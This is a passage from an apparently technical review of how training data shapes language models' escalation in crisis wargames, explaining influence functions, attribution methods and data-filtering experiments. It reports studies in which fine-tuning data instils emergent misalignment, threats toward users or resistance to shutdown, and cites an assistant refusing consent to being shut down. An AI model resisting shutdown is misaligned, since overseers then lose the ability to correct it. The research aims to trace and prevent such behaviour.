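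A hawkish corpus might do the same. If it made a model generally malicious, the model would escalate more, and its difference from the control copy would look like something it had learned about deterrence. But the same model would also give cruel advice about marriages and medicines, so an escalation study should include questions unrelated to war. If escalation rose by 5 points and nothing else changed, the model probably learned something about crises from the texts. If every kind of bad behaviour rose together, the result would do little to explain why ordinary models escalate, since they are not generally malicious.

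Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment depends on the particular training data and can be predicted from how the original model represents the training examples internally. They reject the popular explanation that the data brings out a villainous character the model already knew how to play. If they are right, a hawkish corpus would mostly affect situations that the model already represents as similar to those in the texts, and researchers could estimate which ones before training.

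Even harmless data can produce some misalignment. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular tastes in art and music, and separately on toilet humour. The model's coherent answers were misaligned 5.9 per cent of the time after the first training and 4.5 per cent after the second. When they rescored the same sets of answers with different judge models and cut-offs, misalignment rates ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. Differences of that size could easily obscure a 5-point content effect, so the judge and the cut-off must be the same for every copy.

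Reading the training texts carefully is not enough either. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for small datasets that look like ordinary training data but instil an unrelated behaviour, such as threatening the user or resisting shutdown. They found 6,575 such datasets, most with about 150 questions and answers. In 63 per cent of cases, machine-learning researchers who read samples named a behaviour that the data caused. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time.

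Ye and colleagues went looking for such datasets, so their collection does not show how often ordinary texts have these effects. In a follow-up test of 540 datasets, 96 per cent of those that caused their intended behaviour also caused at least one other. The most common was resistance to shutdown, which appeared with 71 per cent of the datasets. Ye and colleagues suspect that training simply makes the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown instead of giving a stock disclaimer. Similarly, a model in a crisis study that used to reply that it cannot advise on nuclear matters might start choosing options, some of them nuclear, after training on almost any text.

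Random training data alone could raise some behaviours, so Ye and colleagues set a strict rule for the follow-up. They trained 40 models on random samples of ordinary data and accepted a dataset only if its effect was more than three standard deviations above those models' average. In the invented example, if 40 control copies averaged 26 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 points, a single hawkish copy would need to exceed 32 per cent, so the 31 per cent in the table would not count.

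### Adjusting for ability after training

A change in ability may be part of how a corpus affects escalation. Hawkish texts might, for example, teach a model to skim past an opponent's explanations, which would lower its score on reading tests and also make it escalate. Measuring each copy's ability after training and adjusting for it statistically, to compare hawkish and control copies as if they were equally able, could therefore remove part of the corpus's effect.

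Suppose that the hawkish copies scored 4 points lower on ability than the control copies, and that each lost point went with 1 extra point of escalation. The adjustment would shrink the content effect from 5 points to 1, whatever caused the lower ability scores. One point is the better estimate if the hawkish files had more formatting errors and these damaged the model, but the true effect is 5 points if the content taught the model to ignore opponents.

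Adjusting for ability can even create the appearance of an effect that does not exist. For example, hawkish texts might lower ability without affecting escalation, while some training runs go badly by chance, which both lowers ability and raises escalation. If a hawkish copy then matches a control copy in ability, the hawkish copy will tend to have had the better training run. Because better runs lead to less escalation, hawkish texts would seem to reduce it.

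A study can safely adjust for ability measured before training, since the texts cannot have changed it. This helps when the study uses several different starting models. Gentler training and more ordinary text in the mixture help prevent losses of ability during training, which works better than adjusting for them. If a loss remains, the study should report it beside the unadjusted result. Domingues and colleagues did this, marking a result as doubtful when bad behaviour rose and ability fell by more than 5 points.

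### How many answers and how many training runs

Suppose that the true escalation rates are 23 per cent for one copy and 15 per cent for another. The usual formula for the number of answers needed from each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With 0.23 and 0.15, n is about 370. Smaller effects need far more answers, so the 5-point hawkish effect in the invented example would take about 1,300 per copy, and the 2-point pacifist effect more than 7,000.

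The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but all the answers from one trained copy are affected by the same random variation in its training run. Fraser and colleagues repeated each run five times with the same model, data and settings, changing only the random seed. In their most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73 to 82 per cent, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points.

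If escalation rates varied that much between runs, 370 answers from one copy would provide only as much evidence about the corpus as 76 independent answers. The equivalent number of independent answers is n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of answers from one copy and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from the run. Here ρ is 0.04² / (0.19 × 0.81), or about 0.01. Even an unlimited number of answers from one copy would provide no more evidence than about 96 independent ones.

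The only remedy is to train more copies. Even with unlimited answers from each, detecting an 8-point difference would take about four copies per corpus, a 5-point difference about ten, and a 2-point difference more than 60. With three copies, only differences of about 9 points or more would show up reliably. Using the same seeds for the hawkish and control copies can reduce the noise somewhat, because each pair then starts from the same random numbers.

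Published results can change when training is repeated. Schreiber and Goldstein compared insecure with secure code on 12 open models, with two seeds each, and found a significant effect on both seeds in only two models. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference on a ten-point scale was 2.06 with one seed, which was significant, and 0.99 with the other, which was not. When Ye and colleagues retrained on 540 of their datasets, only 66 per cent passed the strict rule again, though most of those that failed had shown weak effects the first time. Domingues and colleagues used one seed per dataset and acknowledge that their error bars exclude variation between training runs.

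### A minimum experiment

The smallest experiment that could separate content from side effects would have six arms.

| Training | What it adds |
|---|---|
| None | The starting rate of escalation |
| Unrelated subject, same style | The effect of more training of any kind |
| Military subject, no stance | The effect of military vocabulary and themes |
| Hawkish | The content effect, compared with the neutral military texts |
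| Diplomatic | The same comparison, for methods of settling disputes |
| Pacifist | The same comparison, for rejecting force |

Ten runs for each of the five corpora is already 50 runs, so the researchers should start with a single proportion of new text. The experiment should be able to detect a content effect of 5 or 6 points but would probably miss the pacifist effect in the invented example.

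The tests should cover general ability, instruction-following, harmful requests and unrelated bad behaviour as well as the crisis questions. The crisis questions should include reworded scenarios, subjects absent from the corpora and questions that ask for free-form moves. The researchers should fix the judge, the scoring rules and the main comparison before they see any results, and report the length of the answers and the share that were unusable.

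Researchers should also check that the training worked. Domingues and colleagues found almost no change in Qwen3.8-27B after training on any of their 13 datasets. They suspect that the model's unusual architecture limited the adapters, which changed the attention mechanism (the part that lets a model relate distant words) in only 16 of its 64 layers. If hawkish copies escalate no more than control copies, researchers should test whether the hawkish copies predict unseen hawkish op-eds better than the controls do. If they do not, the model barely learned the texts, and the result is no evidence against the corpus hypothesis.

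## How influence functions would trace an escalatory choice to documents

Training experiments compare whole corpora, so they cannot easily show whether a model's readiness to threaten comes more from Herman Kahn's books, official doctrine or text-based games. Training-data attribution starts from a choice the model has made, such as a nuclear threat, and scores each training document by how much it contributed. No known published study has done this for escalation between states, though published studies have traced other behaviours, such as an AI's refusal to be shut down.

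### Leaving out one document

The obvious way to measure a document's contribution is to retrain the model without it. At the $35,000 per model that Tice and colleagues paid, this would be expensive for one book, and ranking every document in *Essential-Web v1.0* would cost over $800 trillion. Chance variation between training runs would also hide the effect of a single document. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem among the theoretical weaknesses of defining contribution this way.

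An influence function estimates how removing a document from the training data would change the model's behaviour, without retraining the model. It calculates how fast the behaviour changes as the document's weight in training changes slightly. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

### The derivation

Write θ for the list of all the model's adjustable numbers, and L(z, θ) for the loss on document z, which is the sum of −log p over its tokens. With N documents, pretraining looks for the θ that minimises the average loss:

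J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one document z a little extra weight, ε. Training minimises J(θ) + ε·L(z, θ) instead, and the solution, θ(ε), depends on ε. The gradient, written ∇, is the list of slopes with respect to each number in θ. At a minimum every slope is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε·∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This must stay true as ε changes, so the left side's rate of change is also zero. At ε = 0, that gives

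H·(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹·∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how quickly each slope of the average loss J changes as each parameter changes, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. One document can barely move the parameters in directions where J curves steeply, because even a small move would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the corpus, but it can move them much further where J is nearly flat.

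The last ingredient is the target quantity, f(θ), a single differentiable number that stands for the behaviour. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate

I(z) = df/dε = −∇f·H⁻¹·∇L(z)

A positive score means that giving document z more weight raises f. If f measures escalation, documents with positive scores increase it and those with negative scores reduce it. Adding a second copy of z means setting ε to 1/N, which changes f by about I(z)/N, and removing z changes f by about −I(z)/N.

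Published papers use different sign conventions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the one described here. Sindlinger and colleagues give the document less weight instead of more, and use the loss on an output instead of its log-probability. The two changes cancel, so a positive score still marks a document that makes the output more likely, although their formula has no minus sign. If a paper makes only one of these changes, its scores have the opposite meaning. A reader who overlooks this could mistake documents that restrain a model for ones that make it escalate.

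### A model with two numbers

Suppose a model has only two adjustable numbers, θ₁ and θ₂. The average loss curves four times as sharply along θ₁ as along θ₂, so H = diag(4, 1), a table with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Raising either number makes the model more escalatory, and ∇f = (2, 1). The corpus includes a strategy essay and a transcript of a text-based game.

| | Strategy essay | Game transcript |
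|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss, ∇L | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Shift in the model, −H⁻¹·∇L | (0.5, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Score, I(z) | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Score if H is ignored | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

The transcript has twice the influence of the essay. Escalation is more sensitive to θ₁, but the rest of the corpus constrains θ₁ so tightly that the essay barely changes it. An investigator who ignored H would wrongly rank the essay above the transcript. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, even removing the transcript would lower f by only about 0.002.

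Because the estimate is linear, researchers can approximate the combined influence of many documents by adding up their scores. If Panda and Reddie are right, strategic writing and official doctrine should have a large positive total relative to the amount of text they contain. The same should be true of game transcripts if Lamparth's suspicion about role-playing games is correct.

### Choosing a number that stands for escalation

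The simplest target is the log-probability of one output, such as "launch a missile strike", after a crisis prompt. But a document can raise that probability just by making military words more likely or by teaching the model the format of the game. A difference between two actions is better:

f(θ) = average over scenarios s of [log p(escalatory action | s) − log p(conciliatory action | s)]

Anything that raises both probabilities by the same factor cancels out. If the model assigns a probability of 60 per cent to the strike and 20 per cent to talks, the term in brackets is log 3, or about 1.10.

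Sindlinger and colleagues used a similar contrast on grammar, with pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They subtracted each training sentence's influence on the wrong version from its influence on the right one. Influence on the right version alone was not enough to find the relevant training sentences for two of their four grammatical phenomena, but it worked almost as well as the contrast for the other two.

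Like any test of escalation, an influence study needs more than one scenario. Luo and colleagues, who studied when models decline to answer, averaged their target over 300 questions. They also averaged over the tokens in each answer so that long answers did not count for more. In a crisis study, researchers could solve the length problem by labelling each action with a single letter, provided that they shuffled the letters between runs.

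Long menus are harder. The game by Rivera and colleagues has 27 actions, and a target that compares two of them ignores the other 25. Suppose that a document lowers the probability of a strike from 30 to 25 per cent and the probability of talks from 20 to 10 per cent, because the model now prefers to wait. The difference rises from log 1.5 to log 2.5, although strikes have become rarer. Researchers could instead use the expected escalation score:

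f(θ) = average over s of Σ p(a | s)·w(a)

Here w(a) is the weight that Rivera and colleagues gave to action a. This measure covers every available action, but its ranking of documents depends on the weights. A document that makes the model slightly more likely to choose a nuclear strike could outrank one that makes it much more likely to choose sanctions.

The models reason in writing before they act, so the probability of an action is an average over every piece of reasoning they might have written, which nobody can calculate exactly. Researchers could save one piece of reasoning and apply f only to the action that follows. But if that reasoning ends with "we must strike first", the choice is already nearly settled, and the scores would miss the documents that led the model to that conclusion. If researchers instead applied f to the reasoning as well, its hundreds of words would outweigh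 the one action.

A better but noisier method is to sample many runs and weight each run's gradient by how escalatory its action was:

∇f = average over runs of (w − w̄)·∇log p(reasoning and action)

where w is the score of the run's action and w̄ is the expected score. Reinforcement learning relies on the same identity. It covers the whole process that led to the action, but the estimate is unreliable without a large number of runs.

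In a game of many turns, a threat on day 2 may lead to a strike on day 9. If the other players are copies of the same model, changing a document's weight also changes how they behave. The practical solution is to save game states from early, middle and late turns and calculate f at each one. This traces how the model responds to a situation, but not how the model got into that situation.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trace whole generated sentences to training texts. They make two copies of the model, train one to make the generated sentence more likely and the other to make it less likely, and then compare the copies' losses on each training text. They rank texts by the absolute value of the difference, so an essay urging a first strike and an essay condemning one could rank equally high.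 Keeping the sign would be easy, but they tested only the unsigned version.

### What the approximations give up

For a model with 8 billion adjustable numbers, H would have 64 billion billion entries. It may also have no inverse, because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum and many settings fit the data equally well. Researchers therefore use a related table, the Gauss-Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature. They also add a small constant λ to its diagonal, which is called damping.

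With these changes, the score estimates what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit document z slightly better while keeping its parameters and other outputs close to what they were. This differs from the effect of leaving z out of training from the start. A book that shaped the model's representation of conflict early in pretraining could get a low score, because a small adjustment at the end does not repeat that part of training.

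The ranking also depends on the amount of damping, λ. In the two-number example, the essay scores 4/(4 + λ) and the transcript scores 2/(1 + λ), so the essay ranks higher once λ exceeds 2. With enough damping, the curvature no longer affects the ranking.

Gradient similarity ignores curvature and multiplies the two gradients. It takes little compute but produces the error shown in the last row of the table.

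*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, which keeps a rough approximation of the curvature. TrackStar divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size, then uses random projection to compress billions of entries into 65,536. It then corrects for patterns that many gradients share and scales every gradient to the same length. Chang and colleagues used it to search an 8-billion-parameter model's entire 160-billion-token training corpus for the sources of factual answers.

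The scaling stops long or unusual documents from topping every list, but it also discards the size of each document's effect. In the two-number example, the essay and the transcript would both score about 0.71 after scaling, even if the curvature correction before it were perfect. The correction for shared patterns relies partly on the gradients of the test questions to remove whatever comes from their common template. If every test question concerned escalation, this correction might also remove part of the tendency the researchers were looking for.

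EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) stays closer to the original formula. It treats each of the model's matrices separately and builds the curvature from two small tables, one for the matrix's inputs and one for the gradients of its outputs. It then corrects the curvature along each main direction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the full curvature table would have about 280 trillion entries, while EK-FAC stores about 50 million. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so it cannot capture effects that depend on several layers changing together.

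### From small networks to large language models

Until 2023, according to Anthropic, researchers had applied influence functions only to models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters. That year, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply them to four Anthropic language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

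Grosse and colleagues also had to avoid calculating a gradient for every training passage each time they studied a new output. One solution was to select the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the output. For escalation, this filter would find texts about blockades but miss an account of a price war that taught the same habit of answering threats with threats. The other solution was to compress the gradients of dozens of outputs and compare them all with each passage in a single pass. They scanned at least 10 million passages this way, which was only part of the corpus.

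In their most relevant example, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert. In the smallest model, the top passages included one about Anglican bishops in colonial America, apparently because it contained words such as "continued" and "existing".

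Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was probably imitating characters at an abstract level rather than copying sentences or planning its own survival. They call the evidence against planning weak, because a general planning ability could come from many texts that each have little influence. Similarly, if the most influential passages for a nuclear threat all came from thrillers, that would suggest imitation without ruling out that the model had worked out how to win the game.

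Influence was also spread across many passages. For the outputs examined in the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of all positive influence. No single passage came close to accounting for a whole answer. A search for a single book that made a model escalate would therefore probably fail, and adding up the influence of whole categories of text would be more useful.

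The method can also divide a document's score among its tokens. In a history of the Cuban Missile Crisis, this might show whether the influence came from the passages about threats or those about the settlement. It can't show much more, because the signs of individual tokens' scores proved hard to interpret.

Word order had a surprisingly strong effect on influence scores. Grosse and colleagues wrote test passages about Zorald Pfaff, the invented first president of the Republic of Astrobia. When a passage gave his name before describing his office, it had no more influence on the answer "Zorald Pfaff" than a passage that merely contained the name. A history that describes an air strike before the crisis that led to it might likewise get too low a score. The limitation could lie in influence functions rather than in what models learn.

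### Replacing the choice with a concept

Many texts are influential only because they share words with the chosen output. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, avoid this by changing the target. While a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Certain directions in the space of activations correspond to recognisable concepts, such as malice or flattery. If a is the list of activations at one layer and v is such a direction, the product v·a measures how strongly the concept is present. Concept Influence uses that product as the target:

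f(θ) = v·a(x, θ), and I(z) = −∇(v·a)·H⁻¹·∇L(z)

Here x is a test text. The published formula for Concept Influence omits the minus sign, although the appendix's derivation of ordinary influence functions includes it. With the sign restored, a positive score means that giving document z more weight strengthens the concept.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on four fine-tuning datasets of the kind that causes emergent misalignment: extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the mixtures and had a language model rate from 0 to 100 how evil or sycophantic the resulting models were. They followed earlier work on "persona vectors" to find the directions for these traits.

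For each fine-tuned model, the researchers took the five answers that showed the trait most strongly and calculated how much each training example influenced the concept in those answers. Then they removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and checked whether the trait had weakened. They also trained models on the highest-scoring examples alone.

For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on the top 10 or 20 per cent of examples could make a model more evil than training on the whole mixture. For insecure code, the selected examples produced an evil score roughly ten times that of the full mixture, which scored about 1.

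They also compared two shortcuts that need no gradients. The vector filter scores a training answer by v·a, the strength of the concept in that answer. Projection difference subtracts the strength of the concept in the answer the model would have given anyway, so an example scores highly only if its answer expresses the concept more strongly than the model's own. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference was the best method on the opinions and medical datasets. The vector filter sometimes failed completely when the training subject had little to do with the trait, as with maths mistakes and evil.

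When asked one test question about revenge, the model recommended a weapon but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's activations into many features. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to groups about legal terms, tax relief and dining, while Concept Influence linked it to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

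On real data the advantage was smaller. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2 to 3 per cent of which are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The best result came from training on only the 5 per cent of examples that the vector filter rated safest, which gave the same instruction score with an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept more than 10 per cent of the data, and slightly worse, though within the margin of error, when they kept very little.

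The comparison with ordinary influence functions gives Concept Influence a slight advantage, because it also uses a direction built from labelled examples of the trait. All these tests used fine-tuning examples, and nobody has shown that the method can find the source of a trait among billions of pretraining documents.

### Building and checking an escalation direction

To build an escalation direction, researchers could write several hundred crises and give each one two replies of equal length, one that escalates and one that holds back. The direction is the difference between the average activations:

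v = average a(escalatory replies) − average a(conciliatory replies)

The replies should not come from strategic studies, because a direction built from deterrence texts would tend to pick out other deterrence texts, which would seem to confirm the corpus hypothesis whether or not it was true. As with a control corpus, both replies should use the same military vocabulary. A good escalation direction should give a high score to a courteous ultimatum and a low score to an account of soldiers laying down their arms.

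The direction should then predict choices in crises not used to build it, including crises with free-form moves. Researchers should also check whether it affects those choices. Adding a multiple of v to the activations during a game should make the model escalate more, and subtracting it should make the model escalate less. Adding a random direction of the same length should have neither effect. Researchers should also compare v with the "evil" direction. If the two nearly coincide, the traced documents will be about malice in general.

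Even a direction that passes these checks does not replace the difference in log-probabilities, because a model might represent escalation clearly and still avoid it. The documents that shaped the concept would then be different from those that shaped the choice. Researchers should calculate influence scores for both the direction and the log-probability difference, and trust an explanation more if the same kinds of text rank highest in both.

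### From the finished model back to pretraining

The derivation assumes a single stage of training, but the models in crisis games were pretrained and then post-trained. Pretraining documents can influence the finished model only if the result of post-training depends on where it starts. In practice it does, so the formula needs an assumption about how the starting point affects the result.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, assume that post-training stays close to the pretrained model. They treat the finished model as the minimum of

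L_post(θ) + (α/2)·‖θ − θ_pre‖²

where L_post is the average post-training loss, θ_pre is the pretrained model and α sets the penalty for moving away from it. If a document shifts the pretrained model slightly, the finished model shifts by α·(H_post + αI)⁻¹ times as much, where H_post is the curvature of the post-training loss and I is the identity matrix. The full score is then

I(z) = −∇f(θ_post)·α·(H_post + αI)⁻¹·H_pre⁻¹·∇L(z, θ_pre)

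The published version leaves out the minus sign and the α in front, which changes the sign and size of the scores.

With α = 1, a tenth of the shift survives in a direction where H_post is 9, and all of it survives where H_post is zero. Under this assumption, post-training erases what the model learned in pretraining only where the post-training examples constrain it. If those examples contain nothing like a naval blockade, a tendency learned from war histories could survive almost intact.

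Bao and colleagues checked the assumption on two pairs of small open models and found that fine-tuning had moved the weights by no more than 8 per cent of their size. This supports the assumption that the weights stay close, but a small movement can still change behaviour a great deal. Neither fine-tuned model had been through RLHF. In RLHF the model generates its own answers, so there is no fixed set of texts to define L_post. The formula would need further changes before it could trace GPT-5.2's restraint, which Payne attributes to RLHF.

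In a further test, one of these models wrongly answered that fortune cookies come from China. The most influential Wikipedia article in its pretraining corpus said that they are not a Chinese tradition and that bakers in Kyoto made something very similar in the 19th century. A document can therefore rank first for an answer it contradicts. If a book on deterrence ranked first for a nuclear threat, researchers would still have to read it to learn whether it recommended such threats.

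Grosse and colleagues avoided the extra assumption by tracing the assistant's answers through pretrained models only. Their results show which texts made an answer available to the assistant before post-training, but not why the assistant chose it. Researchers who use this approach to study escalation should first compare the base model and the finished model in the same game states. If the base model usually chooses threats and the finished model usually chooses talks, tracing the base model would explain a tendency that post-training has reversed.

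## Whether attribution scores find the documents that matter

An influence score predicts how a model's behaviour would change if one training document were given more or less weight. To check the prediction, researchers have to change the data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Several teams have done this for grammar, facts, refusals and other behaviours, with mixed results. No known published study has done it for escalation between states.

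### Removing a property and searching for its source

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the cleanest test. They picked a grammatical pattern, such as the correct use of "himself" and "herself", then trained one model on a full corpus and another on only the sentences without that pattern. If the first model got a test item right and the second got it wrong, the first had probably learned the answer from the removed sentences. The researchers then calculated influence scores for the first model and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern.

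The models used the design of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Removing the relevant sentences from the training data had a clear effect on grammar. The largest model scored 86 per cent on words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, but only 54 per cent, close to guessing, when trained without those sentences.

The influence scores were less reliable. For phrases like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten sentences had the right pattern on the largest model. The best figure for reflexives like "himself" was 30 per cent, and the other two patterns fell in between. K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, did best on grammar, and gradient similarity was the weakest method overall.

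Facts were harder to trace. For each fact, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both names, and often sentences with only the rarer name. A model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its corpus covered well, and it lost only 261 of them after the removal. Even for the lost facts, at most 26 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both names. With K-FAC, two-thirds mentioned only one name. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." were also common, and they ranked highly partly because the method scales all gradients to the same length.

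Sindlinger and colleagues also tried BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the distinctive words they share with a query. It found the reflexive sentences every time, while the best influence method found them 30 per cent of the time. It matched the best influence method on one other pattern and did worse on the remaining two and on facts. The comparison on facts somewhat understated how well BM25 can do, since its results improved a lot when the researchers stopped subtracting each sentence's score for the wrong answer.

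Many of the sentences that lacked the pattern were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For reflexives, exact matches were more common for models trained on less text, so models trained on more text may draw more on related constructions. A choice to escalate might likewise depend on accounts of family feuds, which someone searching for texts about escalation probably wouldn't think to include.

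### Facts and methods

An earlier study suggests that models learn methods from a more scattered set of texts than they do facts. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems.

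For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. For the maths problems, the figures were 7 per cent and zero, although the sample contained many of the intermediate steps. The top documents for maths tended to demonstrate a method. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or formulas for calculating slopes, and a document that influenced one slope question usually had a similar influence on the others.

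Answering a threat with a bigger threat is more like a method than a fact. If models learn it the way they learn to calculate slopes, the same documents should influence choices about blockades, border clashes and cyberattacks. Researchers could check this by correlating the documents' attribution scores across scenarios before retraining a model. They would also need control prompts that mention the same weapons and countries but ask for something else, such as a summary, because a high correlation might only reflect shared vocabulary.

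Ruis and colleagues could search only 2.5 billion tokens of the training data, and they acknowledge that the most influential documents for reasoning may be so rare that the sample missed them. A random sample of that size from a corpus of trillions of tokens would include only scattered passages from a hundred strategy books, so researchers looking for the books' influence would have to add the remaining text to the sample deliberately.

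In a small test, they also fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, then removed 300 documents and retrained it, five times for each method of choosing the documents. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. It was 22.15 after random removal, 22.45 after removing the documents ranked highest by gradient similarity, and 23.05 after removing those ranked highest by EK-FAC. So the scores did identify useful documents, but the test was easy. The researchers measured perplexity on the same passages they had used to calculate the scores, and perplexity is almost exactly what those scores predict.

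### A failure on an easier problem

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on what should have been a simple task. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on 20 harmful answers and 230 harmless ones, after which it complied with about 90 per cent of new harmful requests. Training on harmless answers alone left it almost perfectly safe, so the 20 harmful answers were clearly responsible.

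Three gradient-based methods were then used to trace the model's harmful replies to their source. They ranked a harmful training example first between 0.1 and 7.3 per cent of the time, below the 8 per cent expected from picking at random. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the reply and each training example, succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that damping can outweigh the curvature, so the more elaborate methods give much the same ranking as plain gradient similarity, as they often did in this study. This is plausible, but the study did not test EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature more closely.

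Another of Li and colleagues' explanations is weaker. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the model's parameters equally far, although only harmful fine-tuning made it unsafe, and they infer that changes in parameters may not track changes in behaviour. But influence functions also take account of the direction of the change, and equally large changes in different directions can have very different effects on behaviour.

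### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Luo and colleagues tested separately whether the scores pick out important examples and whether deleting those examples changes the model, two questions that earlier tests had combined. They fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 examples. They studied how the models decline to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise.

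For each model, they took the 1,600 highest-scoring examples, which should encourage declining, and the 1,600 lowest-scoring, which should discourage it. For each group, they retrained the model after deleting the examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting their answers. They did the same with random examples.

Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing more examples, or changing the weights more, did not help. Replacing answers with refusals worked far better. After ordinary training, the largest model declined 47 per cent of the unanswerable questions. It declined 50 per cent when the researchers replaced the answers in random examples, 60 per cent when they used the highest-scoring examples, and 63 per cent when they used the lowest-scoring ones.

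A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, had similar results. The largest model scored 84 per cent on one safety test. Deleting the examples with the highest attribution scores lowered this to 83, compared with 81 for deleting random examples. Rewriting them to comply with harmful requests lowered it to 42, compared with 63 for rewriting random examples.

The predicted effects of changing an example's weight mostly did not appear. The predictions strictly apply only to very small changes, so doubling or deleting 1,600 examples may be too large a step. But if the scores cannot be used to predict the effect of deleting documents, they give little reason to say that those documents caused the behaviour.

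Rewriting worked better on the selected examples than on random ones and, for the most part, than on those chosen by other methods, so the scores contain information. But this does not show that the original answers taught the behaviour, because rewriting gives the model something new to learn from each example, and some questions are well suited to teaching it. If researchers rewrote the top-ranked histories of crises so that they ended in talks, a model might escalate less even if the original histories had never made it escalate. That result would encourage Panda and Reddie, but it would reveal little about where escalation came from.

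### When removing documents changes nothing

Rosser and Lee's results in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* were even more discouraging. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 on 25,000 example conversations and studied seven habits it then displayed, such as presenting both sides of an issue or assuring users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples in several ways, removed the top 10 or 25 per cent, and retrained. For almost every habit, this worked no better than removing examples at random, with the clear exception of refusing harmful requests.

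Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples combined "valid" with words like "feelings" or "concern". Yet removing the top 10 per cent did not reduce how often the model told users that their feelings were valid.

Rosser and Lee tested whether their methods could work at all by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which are known to cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove.

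| Method of choosing | Share of removed examples that were bad advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |

The probe is a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, and the judge is another language model that reads each example. EK-FAC, by far the most elaborate of these methods, barely beat random removal. It removed slightly more bad advice than the activation method but reduced misalignment much less, so which bad examples remain may matter as well as how many. Asking a language model which texts encourage escalation is therefore a sensible first step before calculating gradients.

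Rosser and Lee suggest two reasons why removing examples seldom changed the seven habits. Nearly all the examples might contribute a little to each habit. Or the model might have learned an assistant character with these habits earlier, which almost any fine-tuning might bring out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the habits, which fits both explanations. They lean towards the second because the model had already seen similar assistant data in midtraining. When they started from a version without midtraining, filtering worked somewhat better.

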